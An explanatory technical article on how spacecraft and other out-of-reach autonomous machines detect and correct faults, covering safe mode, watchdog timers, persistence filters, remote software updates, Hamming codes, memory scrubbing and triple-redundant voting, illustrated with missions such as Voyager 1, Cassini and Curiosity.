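# Correcting errors in autonomous systems that are out of reach

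## What it means for an autonomous system to be out of reach

An autonomous system is a machine that works for long stretches with nobody steering it. Most such machines stay close to their owners, so when a warehouse robot stops, a technician can walk over and open the casing. Technicians usually can't reach a space probe, a satellite or a robot submarine. These machines must deal with faults using the parts, programs and energy they already carry, or at least last until people elsewhere have understood the problem and sent instructions. Engineers therefore write correction routines in advance, which are procedures that detect a wrong state inside the machine and restore a correct one or, failing that, a safe one.

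How much of the error correction a system must do alone depends on why its operators cannot reach it. They may be unable to touch the machine, their messages may take a long time to arrive, or messages may get through only occasionally. These obstacles often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

### Three obstacles

A robot submarine surveying the underside of a polar ice shelf may be only a few kilometres from the ship that launched it, but nobody can physically reach it. Seawater absorbs most radio waves within metres, so the crew has to communicate with it by sound, which travels farther but carries little data. In open water, the submarine can drop a weight as a last resort, float to the surface and send a distress signal by satellite, but under the ice, dropping the weight would leave it pinned against the underside of the shelf.

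Lack of physical access mainly makes hardware difficult to repair. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a "closed system" as one whose faults cannot practically be removed, and give the hardware of a deep-space probe as an example. Operators can still replace the probe's software by radio for as long as the radio works.

Radio contact with a distant probe is slow because signals can't travel faster than light. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on the planets' positions, according to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. Voyager 1, launched in 1977 and now the most distant spacecraft, reached one light-day from Earth, about 26 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026. A command now takes 24 hours to reach it, and the reply takes another 24. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data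 Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that four days earlier, the mission team had learned that the craft was no longer sending science or engineering data, although its radio carrier signal still arrived. "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft," project manager Suzanne Dodd said of the outage (Foust, *Light-day journey*, 2026). On 27 November the team was still looking for the cause.

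A satellite in low orbit flies only a few hundred kilometres up, so its signals have almost no delay, but a ground station can reach it only while it is above the horizon. A given station sees it for about ten minutes at a time and gets four or five good passes a day, which adds up to less than an hour of contact in twenty-four. Each such period is called a contact window. *KSATlite 10 years*, written by Merlin for a company that rents out ground stations, puts a typical contact at eight minutes, followed by silence until the next station comes into view. An error that occurs just after a pass can go unnoticed for hours. Spending more money can shorten these gaps, though it can't shorten the time a signal takes to reach Voyager. Operators can use more ground stations, and relay satellites can provide continuous coverage, according to NASA's guide to ground systems for small satellites.

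All these cases depend on whether help can arrive before the damage is done. Murray, Day and colleagues (2013) state in *Engineering Resilient Space Systems* that a system has to adapt faster than the effects of a problem spread, and that bringing in human operators makes adapting much slower. By that standard, a satellite can be out of reach when an error drains its battery in an hour, but well within reach when its orbit drifts slowly.

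How reachable a machine is also depends on its condition. Voyager 1 uses thrusters to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that operates it, worries that a diaphragm that is breaking up inside a fuel tank could block the thrusters. If the craft can no longer point its antenna, its operators can't send it corrections.

### From fault to failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures because a correction can be made at different points between the cause of a problem and its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system stops doing what it is meant to do. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, whether a defect, damage or a disturbance from outside.

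An imaginary satellite has a heater that keeps its fuel line from freezing. The control program switches the heater on when the temperature falls below a setting stored in one byte of memory. The setting is 5 degrees Celsius, stored in binary as 00000101. Then a cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, passes through the chip and leaves enough electric charge to flip the second digit. The byte becomes 01000101, which changes the setting to 69 degrees.

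The particle's strike is the fault, and the 69 is the error. Engineers call a flip like this, which does the memory no lasting damage, a bit upset. At first, nothing changes outside the memory. A minute later the program reads the setting, finds the fuel line colder than 69 degrees, turns the heater on and leaves it on. The battery runs down while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, the voltage drops, and the transmitter cuts out, which is the failure. In this vocabulary, the failure of one part also counts as a fault for the next, so the heater controller's failure was an outside disturbance to the power system.

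The chain can break in many places. Operators might load a new setting before the program next reads the old one. The particle might hit the last digit instead and turn the 5 into a 4, which nobody would notice. A mechanical thermostat fitted for some other purpose might cut the heater off at 30 degrees. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause a failure, because the system never needs the wrong value, overwrites it in time, or has redundancy (extra parts, copies or check data), sometimes unplanned, that stops the error. A count of flipped bits is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures. But an error that does no harm today may also be undetected in a program that runs only once, at landing, and could still cause a failure then.

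### Faults that pass and faults that stay

A cosmic ray that flips a digit is a transient fault, one that passes by itself. The digit stays flipped until something rewrites it, so a transient fault can leave a lasting error. A persistent fault, such as a burnt-out chip, a broken wire or a mistake in a program, remains after a restart. It may cause no errors for years if the system never uses the faulty part.

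The usual way to tell a passing disturbance from a dead chip is to correct the error and see whether it comes back. If it does, the fault is still present. This test takes a few seconds on a laboratory bench. On a distant machine, a routine that mistakes a dead chip for a passing disturbance will restart the computer over and over. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will give up a healthy unit and use a spare that the mission may need later.

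Voyager 1 has provided examples of both lasting and transient faults. NASA reported that its November 2023 outage came from a failed memory chip and ended only after engineers moved the affected code elsewhere. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the craft stopped sending data for 48 hours in October 2026 and then resumed by itself, which is how a transient fault would look from Earth. At this distance, sending a message and receiving a reply also takes 48 hours.

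In software, a permanent fault can look transient. Most of the mistakes that remain in a large, well-tested program cause errors only under rare combinations of internal state and outside demands, and engineers often cannot reproduce these errors. A restart clears the error and everything runs well again, but the mistake is still in the program, and the same combination can trigger it again.

### The possible corrections

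*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, distinguishes between clearing an error out of the system and preventing the fault that caused it from producing another. A repair has to do both. Retrying a step, restarting the computer and restoring saved data clear errors. Switching to a spare, working around damage and changing the software deal with the fault.

| Correction | What happens | What information it needs | Can operators or the system undo it? |
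|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The system repeats the step that went wrong | That the step failed, and that repeating it is harmless | A repeated calculation leaves nothing to undo; a repeated thruster firing uses fuel for good |
| Restart | The computer shuts down and starts again from its stored programs | Only that something is wrong, provided the stored programs are intact | No; whatever was in working memory is gone |
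| Restore saved data | An earlier copy replaces the present data | When the error began, so that the copy is older than the error | Only if the system keeps the present data as well |
| Switch to a spare | A duplicate unit takes over | Which unit is at fault, and whether the spare works | Usually, while the old unit and the switch still work |
| Work around the damage | The system does the job another way, without the broken part | What exactly has broken, and what the remaining parts can do | Usually, if only commands and settings have changed |
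| Change the software | New code replaces old code | The cause, the present contents of memory, and a tested replacement | Only if the old version is still on board and something can still reinstall it |

A restart requires the least knowledge of any remedy, which makes it attractive when no one is available to help. But it often destroys the evidence of what went wrong, so if the trouble returns, operators may know no more about it than they did before. Restoring saved data can also bring back the error. If the error has gone unnoticed for a week, yesterday's copy contains it too.

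Workarounds require a great deal of knowledge, and so far people have supplied most of it. The Galileo probe lost the use of its main antenna on the way to Jupiter, and the planned mission could not succeed without it. Its operators found other ways to use the craft and eventually met the scientific goals. Murray and colleagues credit both the operators' ingenuity and the flexibility of the design. They add that even a spacecraft and its operators together can adapt to only some of the ways the designers' assumptions may turn out wrong, and that a spacecraft alone can adapt to fewer.

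A software change has the widest range of outcomes. It can fix errors that a restart can't, but it can also disable the radio receiver. The old version may then be intact in memory, but no one can order the system to restore it. A correction can be undone only if the earlier state still exists and something can return the system to it. A technician can nearly always do that for a system on a bench, but a probe has to be returned to its earlier state by radio or by a routine already on board.

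It is natural to try the least drastic corrections first. Avižienis and colleagues describe returning to a saved state and moving to a new state as forms of error handling, and a designer can use the second when the first does not help. If operators on Earth tried all six corrections in the table one after another, waiting each time for the result, signal travel alone would take about four and a half hours for Mars at its farthest and twelve days for Voyager 1. Many spacecraft can wait that long in safe mode, a minimal state in which they maintain power, temperature and communication until they receive instructions, but only if the error leaves those functions intact.

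### Ten errors a year

Each correction in the table fixes one error. A system has to survive all of its errors, and whether it does can depend on how they are distributed.

A system might suffer ten errors a year and need a full day to recover from each. During that day its backup computer is busy and its battery is low, so it has nothing to spare for a second error. It survives all ten if they come evenly, about one every five weeks, but it may be lost if two arrive on the same day. The yearly total and the recovery routine are the same in both cases, and the routine can handle any single error.

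Even when errors are unrelated, overlaps are more likely than the total suggests. If the ten errors fall at random through the year, there is about a 22 percent chance that at least two come within 24 hours of each other. Over ten years, fewer than one such system in ten would avoid an overlap. If a single solar storm causes three of the year's errors in an afternoon, an overlap is certain.

The error distribution is how errors are spread over time, place, kind and severity, and the extent to which they occur together. Five aspects of it affect the design of a correction routine.

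Rate is the number of errors in a given period. At 400 errors a year, a routine that takes a day to correct each one falls behind, even if they are evenly spaced. Timing is whether errors come steadily, in bursts, or at a moment such as a landing, when the system can't spare a day to correct one. Location is where in the system they occur. Two flipped bits in the same byte can defeat a check built to correct one, though they may be easy to repair when they are far apart in memory. Kind includes whether the underlying faults are transient or persistent. Ten restarts might clear ten bit upsets, but replacing ten burnt-out units takes ten spares, more than most machines carry.

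Errors are dependent when one makes another more likely. Independent errors coincide only by accident, but errors with a common origin tend to occur together. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that causes errors in several components at once. Engineers call the failure of several parts from one cause a common-cause, or shared-cause, failure. Avižienis and colleagues also warn that a design can tolerate only the classes of fault its designers assumed, and that one way protection falls short is when parts that were assumed to fail separately fail together. A spare computer of the same make, in the same box, protects well against a worn-out chip but may give no protection against a radiation burst that upsets both computers.

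## How onboard correction routines are designed

Engineers write most of a spacecraft's correction routines before launch, when nobody knows which errors will occur. But they can decide in advance which measurements the craft will monitor, how far each may vary, and what will happen when one goes past its limit. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs Voyager 1, sets out rules for this work in *Fault Protection* (1995). Under these rules, a routine goes on board only if operators can't practically respond to the fault, or if the fault needs action within two weeks. The operators still have to work out the cause and return the craft to normal.

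Some faults need correcting in less than an hour. *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* (Morgan, 2005) gives an example from Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn. If a valve had failed to close after the craft pressurized its fuel tanks, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first measurement arrived on Earth.

### From a reading to a response

The imaginary satellite whose heater setting jumped from 5 to 69 degrees could have carried a routine to correct the error. A small program called a monitor reads the temperature of the fuel line once a minute and compares it with a limit, say 30 degrees. Each reading above the limit adds one to a counter, and a normal reading resets it to zero. When the counter reaches three, the monitor triggers a response, which reloads the heater setting from a protected copy. The routine then waits ten minutes and reads the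 temperature again. If the line is still too hot, the routine switches to a spare heater controller, and if that also fails, it puts the satellite into safe mode.

According to Morgan, JPL's designs include a monitor, a limit and a counter as standard parts. Engineers call the counter a persistence filter. It screens out stray readings, and can also give equipment time to start up or let another monitor detect the fault first. The check after the response needs care, because a craft that has just switched units may look unhealthy for a while. NASA JPL suggests relaxing the limits as part of the response, so that the first correction doesn't set off a second. Under its rules, designs should also have several levels of response where possible, starting with the mildest.

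Cassini escalated its responses in this way in September 2007, when a cosmic ray switched off its radio transmitter's amplifier. The craft ran the response specific to the amplifier three times, went into safe mode, and ended up on the spare amplifier (Morgan, 2011, *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*). The operators later added a routine for all 192 of the craft's electronic power switches, any of which a cosmic ray could trip. The routine reads one switch a second and acts if a switch is tripped on three passes in a row. For one instrument's switch, it logs the event, commands the switch off and turns on a replacement heater to keep the instrument warm.

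None of these steps identifies the fault. A hot fuel line might mean a corrupted setting or a jammed relay, and the routine tries its fixes in order. Schulte and Spencer (2018), in *On-Board Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Autonomous Proximity Operations*, describe this as normal practice, with engineers doing the diagnosis at design time and tying each symptom directly to a response. They built an alternative that checks for each possible fault in turn before choosing a fix, and it worked in drone flights and in a simulated capture of a Mars sample container. Projects have been slow to adopt such designs. Schulte and Spencer report that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compared a related method with ordinary rules for its solar probe. The laboratory found that both could express everything it needed and that the newer method was easier to review, but it kept the ordinary rules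 because they had already flown on many missions.

### Safe mode

Safe mode is useful against undiagnosed faults because it does much the same thing whatever the cause. A typical NASA JPL spacecraft stops its current list of commands, turns off everything inessential, and moves to an orientation that keeps it from overheating or freezing. It also switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries little data but doesn't need to be pointed precisely. When the aims of safe mode conflict, JPL puts the safety of the hardware first, receiving commands second, and sending data third. Receiving ranks above sending because operators may still be able to rescue a craft that can't reply, but not one that can't receive commands.

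JPL expects a craft to last at least two weeks in safe mode. Two weeks was a reasonable allowance for Cassini on the way to Saturn, but it was too long after the craft arrived in 2004, because Cassini then had to make three course corrections on every orbit and a long recovery could have put it off course. Recovery was slow because the low-gain antenna sent data at 5 bits per second, a rate at which a thousand characters of status data take almost half an hour. The team added a response that switched to the main antenna an hour after safe mode began and raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second, which cut the time for the same data to about four seconds.

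By 2011, Cassini had gone into safe mode six times. Cosmic rays caused two of these, and mistakes in the operators' commands caused two more. The other two came from an oversensitive setting in the attitude software and a backup star sensor that was out of line with the main one. To keep the design simple, JPL's rules don't require routines against operators' mistakes or design errors, but Cassini's general response dealt with both.

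Safe mode is a program, so it can't run if the main computer loses power. Cassini's power system had a separate routine for that case. When the voltage stayed too low for a set time, the routine isolated all three of the spacecraft's nuclear generators, cut off nonessential equipment, restored a steady voltage and switched the essential units back on, including the computer. The computer then reconnected the generators that still worked and started safe mode.

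### Timers that act on silence

A frozen program can't detect that it has frozen, so designers add a watchdog timer, a countdown that working software has to keep resetting. If the software stops or falls behind, the countdown reaches zero and the timer restarts the computer or halts the activity.

NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, had a watchdog of this kind. On 9 April 2021 it ended a high-speed rotor test while the flight computer was changing from pre-flight to flight mode, according to NASA's *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14* (2021). The software had missed the watchdog's strict timing requirements during the change. The helicopter was unharmed. The team changed the commands so that flights could go ahead, with a 15 percent chance that the watchdog would trip again and force another attempt. In June, NASA reported, the team installed new software as a permanent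 fix, tested it by spinning the rotors slowly, and then flew the helicopter.

A watchdog can't detect a program that resets the countdown on time but computes wrong results. This gap is serious because flight software behaves incorrectly more often than it stops responding, as NASA warned in a 2023 technical bulletin. NASA added that rebooting does not reliably fix the problem.

Another timer detects prolonged silence from Earth. Cassini's command-loss timer counted down from a value of several days, and every command that arrived reset it. At zero, the craft responded as if it had lost the ability to receive commands. It went into safe mode and waited 15 hours for operators to try to reach it. Then it began swapping parts of its radio system, pausing for five to seven hours after each group of changes. After almost six days it switched to its other main computer, which went through the same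 steps. The cycle would have continued until a command got through.

The timer runs out whether the spacecraft's receiver is broken or an antenna on the ground has failed. If operators send nothing for several days, a healthy spacecraft will start swapping good radios for spares.

### Limits on repeated attempts

In JPL's designs, responses other than the command-loss response switch themselves off after their last action, so that a false alarm that never clears can't keep the craft restarting or changing units forever. A response that has switched itself off can't deal with a real fault the next day unless someone turns it back on. The command-loss response has to keep repeating because no one can turn it back on if the craft can't receive commands.

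A restart also needs an intact program to start from. Holloway, Denison and colleagues explain in *Six Years and 184 Tickets* (2023) that the Mars rover Curiosity has four memory zones for this, each large enough for a complete copy of its flight software. Operators select two of the zones, which typically hold identical copies of the current version, and the rover can try to start from either. This protects it against damaged memory but not against a mistake in the program, which both copies contain. The rover can't switch to the other two zones by itself, even in an emergency, so using them requires a command from Earth and a working radio.

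Curiosity also has a second computer. After part of that computer's memory failed, engineers wrote a separate version of the software for it and installed that version in December 2020 so that the computer could serve as an emergency backup.

### The price of a false alarm

The length of a persistence filter is a compromise between false alarms and delay. Suppose a monitor takes one reading a second, and each reading independently has a 1 percent chance of being false. If a single false reading triggers the response, a false alarm occurs about every 100 seconds.

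If a monitor takes one reading per second, and each reading has a 0.01 probability of being false, the chance that any particular three in a row are all false is 0.01³, or one in a million. A million seconds is 11.6 days. The average wait for three false readings in a row is slightly longer, because a run of four contains two overlapping groups of three, so the groups tend to bunch together. For a false-reading probability *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ readings, which here is 1,010,100 seconds, or about 11.7 days.

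| Bad readings required in a row | Average time to a false alarm | Extra delay before responding to a lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | None |
| 2 | 2.8 hours | 1 second |
| 3 | 11.7 days | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 3.2 years | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 320 years | 4 seconds |

On these figures, an extra second of delay makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, but sometimes the response can't wait that long. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) requires each response to finish before the fault does its damage. If a fault becomes irreversible after ten seconds and the response takes eight, the monitor can wait for three readings at most. A filter is also slow to catch a fault that comes and goes. A loose connection that shows up in half of the readings would trigger a single-reading monitor after an average of two seconds, but would take an average of 14 seconds to produce three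 bad readings in a row.

False alarms also add up across the craft. A hundred independent monitors, each raising one false alarm every 12 days, would together produce one about every three hours.

The calculation assumes that false readings are independent of one another. If 1 percent of readings are still false, but each false reading has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, false readings come in bursts that average ten readings. A burst starts about every 1,000 seconds, and 81 percent of bursts last for at least three readings. The three-in-a-row monitor then gives a false alarm about every 21 minutes, roughly 800 times as often as before, although the share of false readings hasn't changed. If a sensor sticks at a wrong value, no filter of any length will help.

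Bursts of this kind are plausible in orbit. NASA's *On-Orbit Fault Recovery* advises operators of small satellites to check whether faults coincide with passes over the poles or the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the Earth's radiation belt dips close to the surface. Radiation upsets are most likely in these regions, so a satellite may get most of its false readings during a few minutes of each orbit. An engineer who sizes the filter from the daily average alone will make it too short.

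A second, independent way of detecting the fault can help where a longer count can't. NASA JPL requires one where a faulty sensor could trigger a drastic response, such as an irreversible hardware swap, and both detections must then agree. For milder responses, designers mostly accept false alarms and try to make them harmless. Most missions have at least one false alarm, according to NASA's draft handbook. It suggests asking what the worst result would be if a limit or count were three times as large, or a tenth as large.

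### When stopping is dangerous

A false alarm does little harm while a probe is coasting between planets. With its engine off, the probe follows the same path whether or not its computer is busy, and it can usually spend two weeks in safe mode without missing anything essential.

Stopping to wait for advice from Earth can ruin a spacecraft's attempt to enter orbit. In July 2004 Cassini had to fire its engine at the right moment, and for long enough, to let Saturn's gravity capture it. If a routine had shut the engine down to wait for advice, the craft could have passed Saturn before anyone on Earth knew. A descending lander has no safe state to wait in. Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 after spurious sensor signals led to an early engine shutdown, according to NASA's software engineering handbook.

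During critical events such as orbit insertion and landing, JPL reverses its usual priorities, so the craft finishes the manoeuvre first and protects itself afterwards. Engineers call a design fail-safe if it retreats to a safe state after a fault, and fail-operational if it keeps working through the fault. Under NASA's draft handbook, expensive missions should be fail-safe most of the time and fail-operational for critical faults during these events. An ordinary list of commands stays cancelled after a fault, while a critical one resumes once the fault response finishes. Engineers may also switch off certain monitors during these events, which prevents false alarms from them but leaves the craft unprotected if the fault is real.

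Cassini's engineers judged excess pressure in the fuel tanks so unlikely during the burn at Saturn that they left out the routines to guard against it. They did prepare automatic swaps in case a helium valve stuck shut or a pressure regulator failed. The burn went ahead without a fault, so it didn't test those swaps.

In some situations between coasting and landing, a craft can't safely stop but can safely back away. In Schulte and Spencer's design, a spacecraft close to another object retreats as soon as it detects a fault, and only then starts to diagnose it.

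### Replacing the software from Earth

Operators can also change the routines after launch, or replace the whole program. An update passes through several stages, and the old software still works during most of them.

A full software update for Curiosity is almost 22 megabytes, too large to send at once. Holloway and colleagues describe compressing it and splitting it into about 50 files, which travel to the rover directly from Earth or through spacecraft orbiting Mars. The rover keeps running its old version during the transfer. For a 2018 update to the European orbiter Mars Express, operators loaded the new software into spare memory banks, New Atlas reported.

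The computer next checks the file's integrity, typically by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from every byte, and comparing it with the one the sender calculated. If a bit has flipped on the way, the numbers will almost certainly differ. Smaller changes also need a check of the memory. Curiosity's procedure for altering a running program includes validating the memory's contents before and after each write. These checks can show that the right bytes are in the right place, but they can't detect faults that were already in the program when it was sent.

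Engineers can try a new version of onboard software before installing it. After Curiosity landed in August 2012, they planned to run the new version on its main computer without installing it, as one can run an operating system from a disc without changing the one on the hard drive (The Planetary Society, *Curiosity sol 4*, 2012). A restart would bring back the old version, which would still be installed. Ben Cichy, a JPL software engineer, called this a "toe dip" (Computerwoche, *NASA to upgrade rover's software, enabling it to move, use robotic arm*). The engineers planned to install the software on the main computer the next day and start on the backup the day after that, so for a day a mistake in the new version could have disabled only one of the two computers.

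Functional tests take longer. Mars Express was 144.6 million kilometres from Earth when its operators sent the command to restart, and they waited about an hour for a signal. Radio travel accounted for only 16 minutes of that. The signal confirmed the restart, but the team still planned seven or eight days of tests before switching the scientific instruments back on (ESA, 2018).

The last stage is the fallback, which has to work when the new software doesn't. Curiosity's operators make most small changes with hot patches, which alter only the working memory. The rover reapplies these patches at each start except when it starts in safe mode, so a bad hot patch is gone when the rover needs a clean program. Operators can reverse a permanent patch only by sending another, which requires a rover that can still receive it. Holloway and colleagues recall that the Viking 1 lander permanently lost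 contact after a patch overwrote the software it needed to communicate with Earth.

Operators can update correction routines as the errors change. The gyroscopes that help Mars Express keep its orientation are wearing out, so the craft now relies mainly on cameras that track the stars. Operators used to turn the gyroscopes on whenever the craft fired its thrusters to slow its reaction wheels, in case the cameras lost track. A patch sent in 2025 added a monitor that turns them on only if a camera loses track. To write the patch, engineers had to retrieve 33-year-old Microsoft software and work out the changes by hand, according to *Mars Express Updates Software and Extends Its Lifetime Until 2034* (2025).

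### Faults outside the design

Design documents record what engineers intended and why, such as the decision to have Cassini wait 15 hours before swapping its radios. They can't show how a craft will behave under faults nobody foresaw, or its actual coverage, which is the probability that it will detect and correctly handle a fault once one occurs.

Onboard correction routines reflect their designers' assumptions about future errors. Morgan writes that, to keep responses predictable, the design must assume that no new fault occurs until the response to the first has finished, and that any further alarms in the meantime are symptoms of the first fault. Even unrelated errors, on a satellite that has ten a year for example, will sometimes overlap and break that assumption. NASA JPL aims for recovery from overlapping faults, but only where the faults and the routines for them are independent.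 Under a sample requirement in NASA's draft handbook, no single permanent hardware fault may cause the loss of a mission, but an accompanying note exempts design errors that break several units at once.

Engineers disagree about how far to trust their estimates of which faults are likely. Some institutions guard only against the most probable failures, while others try to cover every credible one. The draft handbook recommends the broader approach, because the parts that fail in flight are often those that engineers had rated unlikely to fail or hadn't considered. It also recommends protecting vital functions whatever the cause of a fault. Before Cassini's launch, for example, its engineers formally waived protection against a leaking pressure regulator because they thought a leak was very unlikely. A month into the flight, the regulator was leaking a thousand times faster than the worst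 case they had seen in tests.

Testing before launch brings a routine's behaviour closer to what its designers intended, if engineers carry it out. NASA's *Mars Observer Attitude Control Fault Protection* (1994) reports that, after the probe was lost, investigators found nobody had tested its fault-protection software on the actual spacecraft before launch. JPL has also had numerous cases in which a supposedly redundant system failed to switch to its backup, and it says a systematic search of the design could have predicted them. Ground tests could not have caught some other faults. Morgan lists two among the six events that put Cassini into safe mode: a misaligned star sensor, which the project's test facility couldn't model, and an oversensitive attitude setting, which only flight could reveal.

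## Theory: correcting errors that occur independently

If errors are independent, engineers can calculate how often two will coincide from how often each occurs alone. They can then work out how much protection a few check bits or a spare computer will give. The calculations below all assume independence, and they can greatly overstate the protection when errors cluster or share a cause.

### Finding one wrong bit

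In the 1940s Bell Telephone Laboratories built two computers out of 8,900 relays, which are electrically operated switches. Two or three relays failed on a typical day. The computers checked their own work, so these failures didn't lead to undetected wrong answers, but they often stopped a calculation, which was a nuisance at night and at weekends, when the machines ran unattended. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, described how a machine could correct such errors itself. He expected the first users to include machines that had to run unattended for long periods with little standby equipment.

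The simplest check on stored data is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen so that the total number of ones is even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, which reveals an error but not its position. Hamming's code uses several parity bits, each covering a different group of positions, so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the error.

Suppose the imaginary satellite stores its heater setting of 5 degrees in four bits, 0101. The code puts these bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word, and parity bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. A cosmic ray then flips the bit in position 3.

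| Position | Position in binary | Contents | Correct word | After the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | Parity bit A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 010 | Parity bit B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 011 | Data | 0 | **1** |
| 4 | 100 | Parity bit C | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | Data | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | Data | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | Data | 1 | 1 |

The data bits now read 1101, or 13 degrees. Check A covers every position whose binary number ends in 1, which means positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. It fails because they now contain three ones, an odd number. Check B covers the positions with a 1 in the middle (2, 3, 6 and 7), and it also fails. Check C covers the positions that begin with 1 (4, 5, 6 and 7). It passes because they contain two ones. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the results in the order C, B, A are 011, which is binary for 3. The computer flips position 3 back, which restores the setting to 5 degrees.

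With *k* parity bits there are 2^*k* possible patterns of passes and failures. To protect *m* data bits, the code needs a different pattern for an error in each of the *m* + *k* positions and one more for no error, so 2^*k* must be at least *m* + *k* + 1. Four data bits need three parity bits, but 64 need only seven. Longer words therefore need fewer parity bits per data bit, although each word is more likely to contain two errors.

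This code cannot correct two errors. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, check A covers both and passes, while B and C fail. The result is 110, or 6, so the computer flips the bit in position 6, which was correct. The setting is now 11 degrees, and all three checks pass.

Hamming's remedy was to add one more parity bit that covers the whole word. A single flip makes this overall check fail, but two flips cancel out and let it pass. If the overall check passes but some of the others fail, the computer can conclude that at least two bits are wrong. It can't repair them, but it can avoid adding another error and fetch a clean copy from elsewhere. Three flips can still look like one and lead to a false repair. For 64 data bits, the seven parity bits and the overall one make a 72-bit word, a common size in computer memory.

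Codes with more check bits can handle more errors, and the designer can choose how much of that capacity to use for correction and how much for detection. Hamming measured the distance between two valid words as the number of positions in which they differ. If every pair differs in at least five positions, the code can correct two errors, or correct one and detect up to three, or correct none and detect up to four. On a distant machine, detection alone makes sense for data with a clean copy on board, because the machine can restore the copy rather than risk a false repair that leaves no trace. Data with no second copy may need the code to correct two errors.

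### Scrubbing

A code that corrects one error per word fails if a second error occurs in the same word before the computer has repaired the first. Words that a program rarely reads can collect errors for months. Scrubbing prevents this by reading all of the memory at regular intervals, correcting single errors and writing the results back.

If cosmic rays flip one bit in every million per day, a memory of 100 million 72-bit words has 7,200 flips a day, nearly all in different words. A 72-bit word contains 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs of bits, and the chance that both bits of a given pair flip on the same day is (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁻¹². The expected number of words with two flips is therefore 100 million × 2,556 × 10⁻¹², or about 0.26 a day.

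If the computer scrubs the memory every hour, each bit is a 24th as likely to flip between passes as it is over a full day. The chance of a double error in any one interval therefore falls by a factor of 24², or 576. There are 24 intervals in a day, so the daily total falls by a factor of 24, to about 0.011.

| Time between scrubs | Words read per second | Uncorrectable words per day | Average wait for one |
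|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,200 | 0.26 | 4 days |
| One hour | 28,000 | 0.011 | 94 days |
| One minute | 1.7 million | 0.00018 | 15 years |

Without scrubbing, the number of double errors grows with the square of the time, and after 100 days about 2,500 words would be beyond repair.

The number of uncorrectable words is also proportional to the square of the upset rate, so ten times the rate produces a hundred times as many. If an engineer's estimate of the upset rate in orbit is off by a factor of three, the predicted rate of memory failures will be off by a factor of nine.

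Scrubbing more often doesn't help with persistent faults. Suppose damage to the chips has left 10,000 of the 100 million words with one permanently wrong bit each. The code can correct only one wrong bit per word, so a flip in any of the other 71 bits immediately makes the word uncorrectable. This happens about 0.7 times a day across the 10,000 words, however often the computer scrubs. These words cause more uncorrectable errors than the rest of the memory, so the computer has to stop using them or switch to spare memory.

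### Three computers and a vote

Hamming's code protects data that should stay the same. If a processor adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, it will store the 5 with correct parity bits. One way to catch such an error is to have three processors do the same calculation and take the majority answer, a method called triple modular redundancy.

Let *p* be the probability that a processor, or channel, fails. The vote goes wrong if two or three channels fail. There are three ways to choose the two that fail, so the probability of exactly two failures is 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The probability of three is *p*³. Together they give

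3*p*² − 3*p*³ + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each channel fails with probability 0.01, the vote fails with probability of about 0.0003, which is about 34 times less often. If each channel fails with probability 0.1, the improvement is less than fourfold. At 0.5, voting makes no difference, and above 0.5 the majority is more likely to be wrong than any one channel.

On a long mission, three computers that vote can be less reliable than one. Suppose faults are persistent, nobody repairs the computers, and each has a constant hazard rate (the same chance of failing in every hour it is still working) that gives it an average life of ten years. After one year, a single computer has a 9.5 percent chance of having failed, against 2.5 percent for the voting set. The chances are equal after 6.9 years, and by year ten they are 63 percent for the single computer and 69 percent for the voting set. The voting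 set's average life is only 8.3 years because it stops working when a second computer fails. Plain voting is therefore a poor choice for a ten-year flight without repairs if persistent faults are the main danger. Transient faults are different because the two good computers can supply the third with correct data and restore the full set before the next error.

The voter can fail too, as John von Neumann pointed out in his 1956 work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If the voter gives the wrong output with probability *e*, the chance of a wrong result is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³). With *p* at 0.01 and *e* at 0.001, it is 0.0013, and most of that comes from the voter. Better channels can't bring this chance below *e*. If *e* is one sixth or more, a signal decays over repeated rounds of voting until it is no better than a coin toss.

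Designers can triple the voters as well, so that each feeds one channel of the next stage. A faulty voter then spoils only one channel, and the next vote corrects it. The guidance computer of the Saturn V Moon rocket worked this way, according to *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Breuer and Carlan, 1982). Its engineers wanted a 0.99 chance of surviving a 250-hour mission, and they estimated that a comparable computer without redundancy would have only a 0.63 chance. They divided the central logic into seven modules, tripled each one, and used 395 voters to compare 155 signals.

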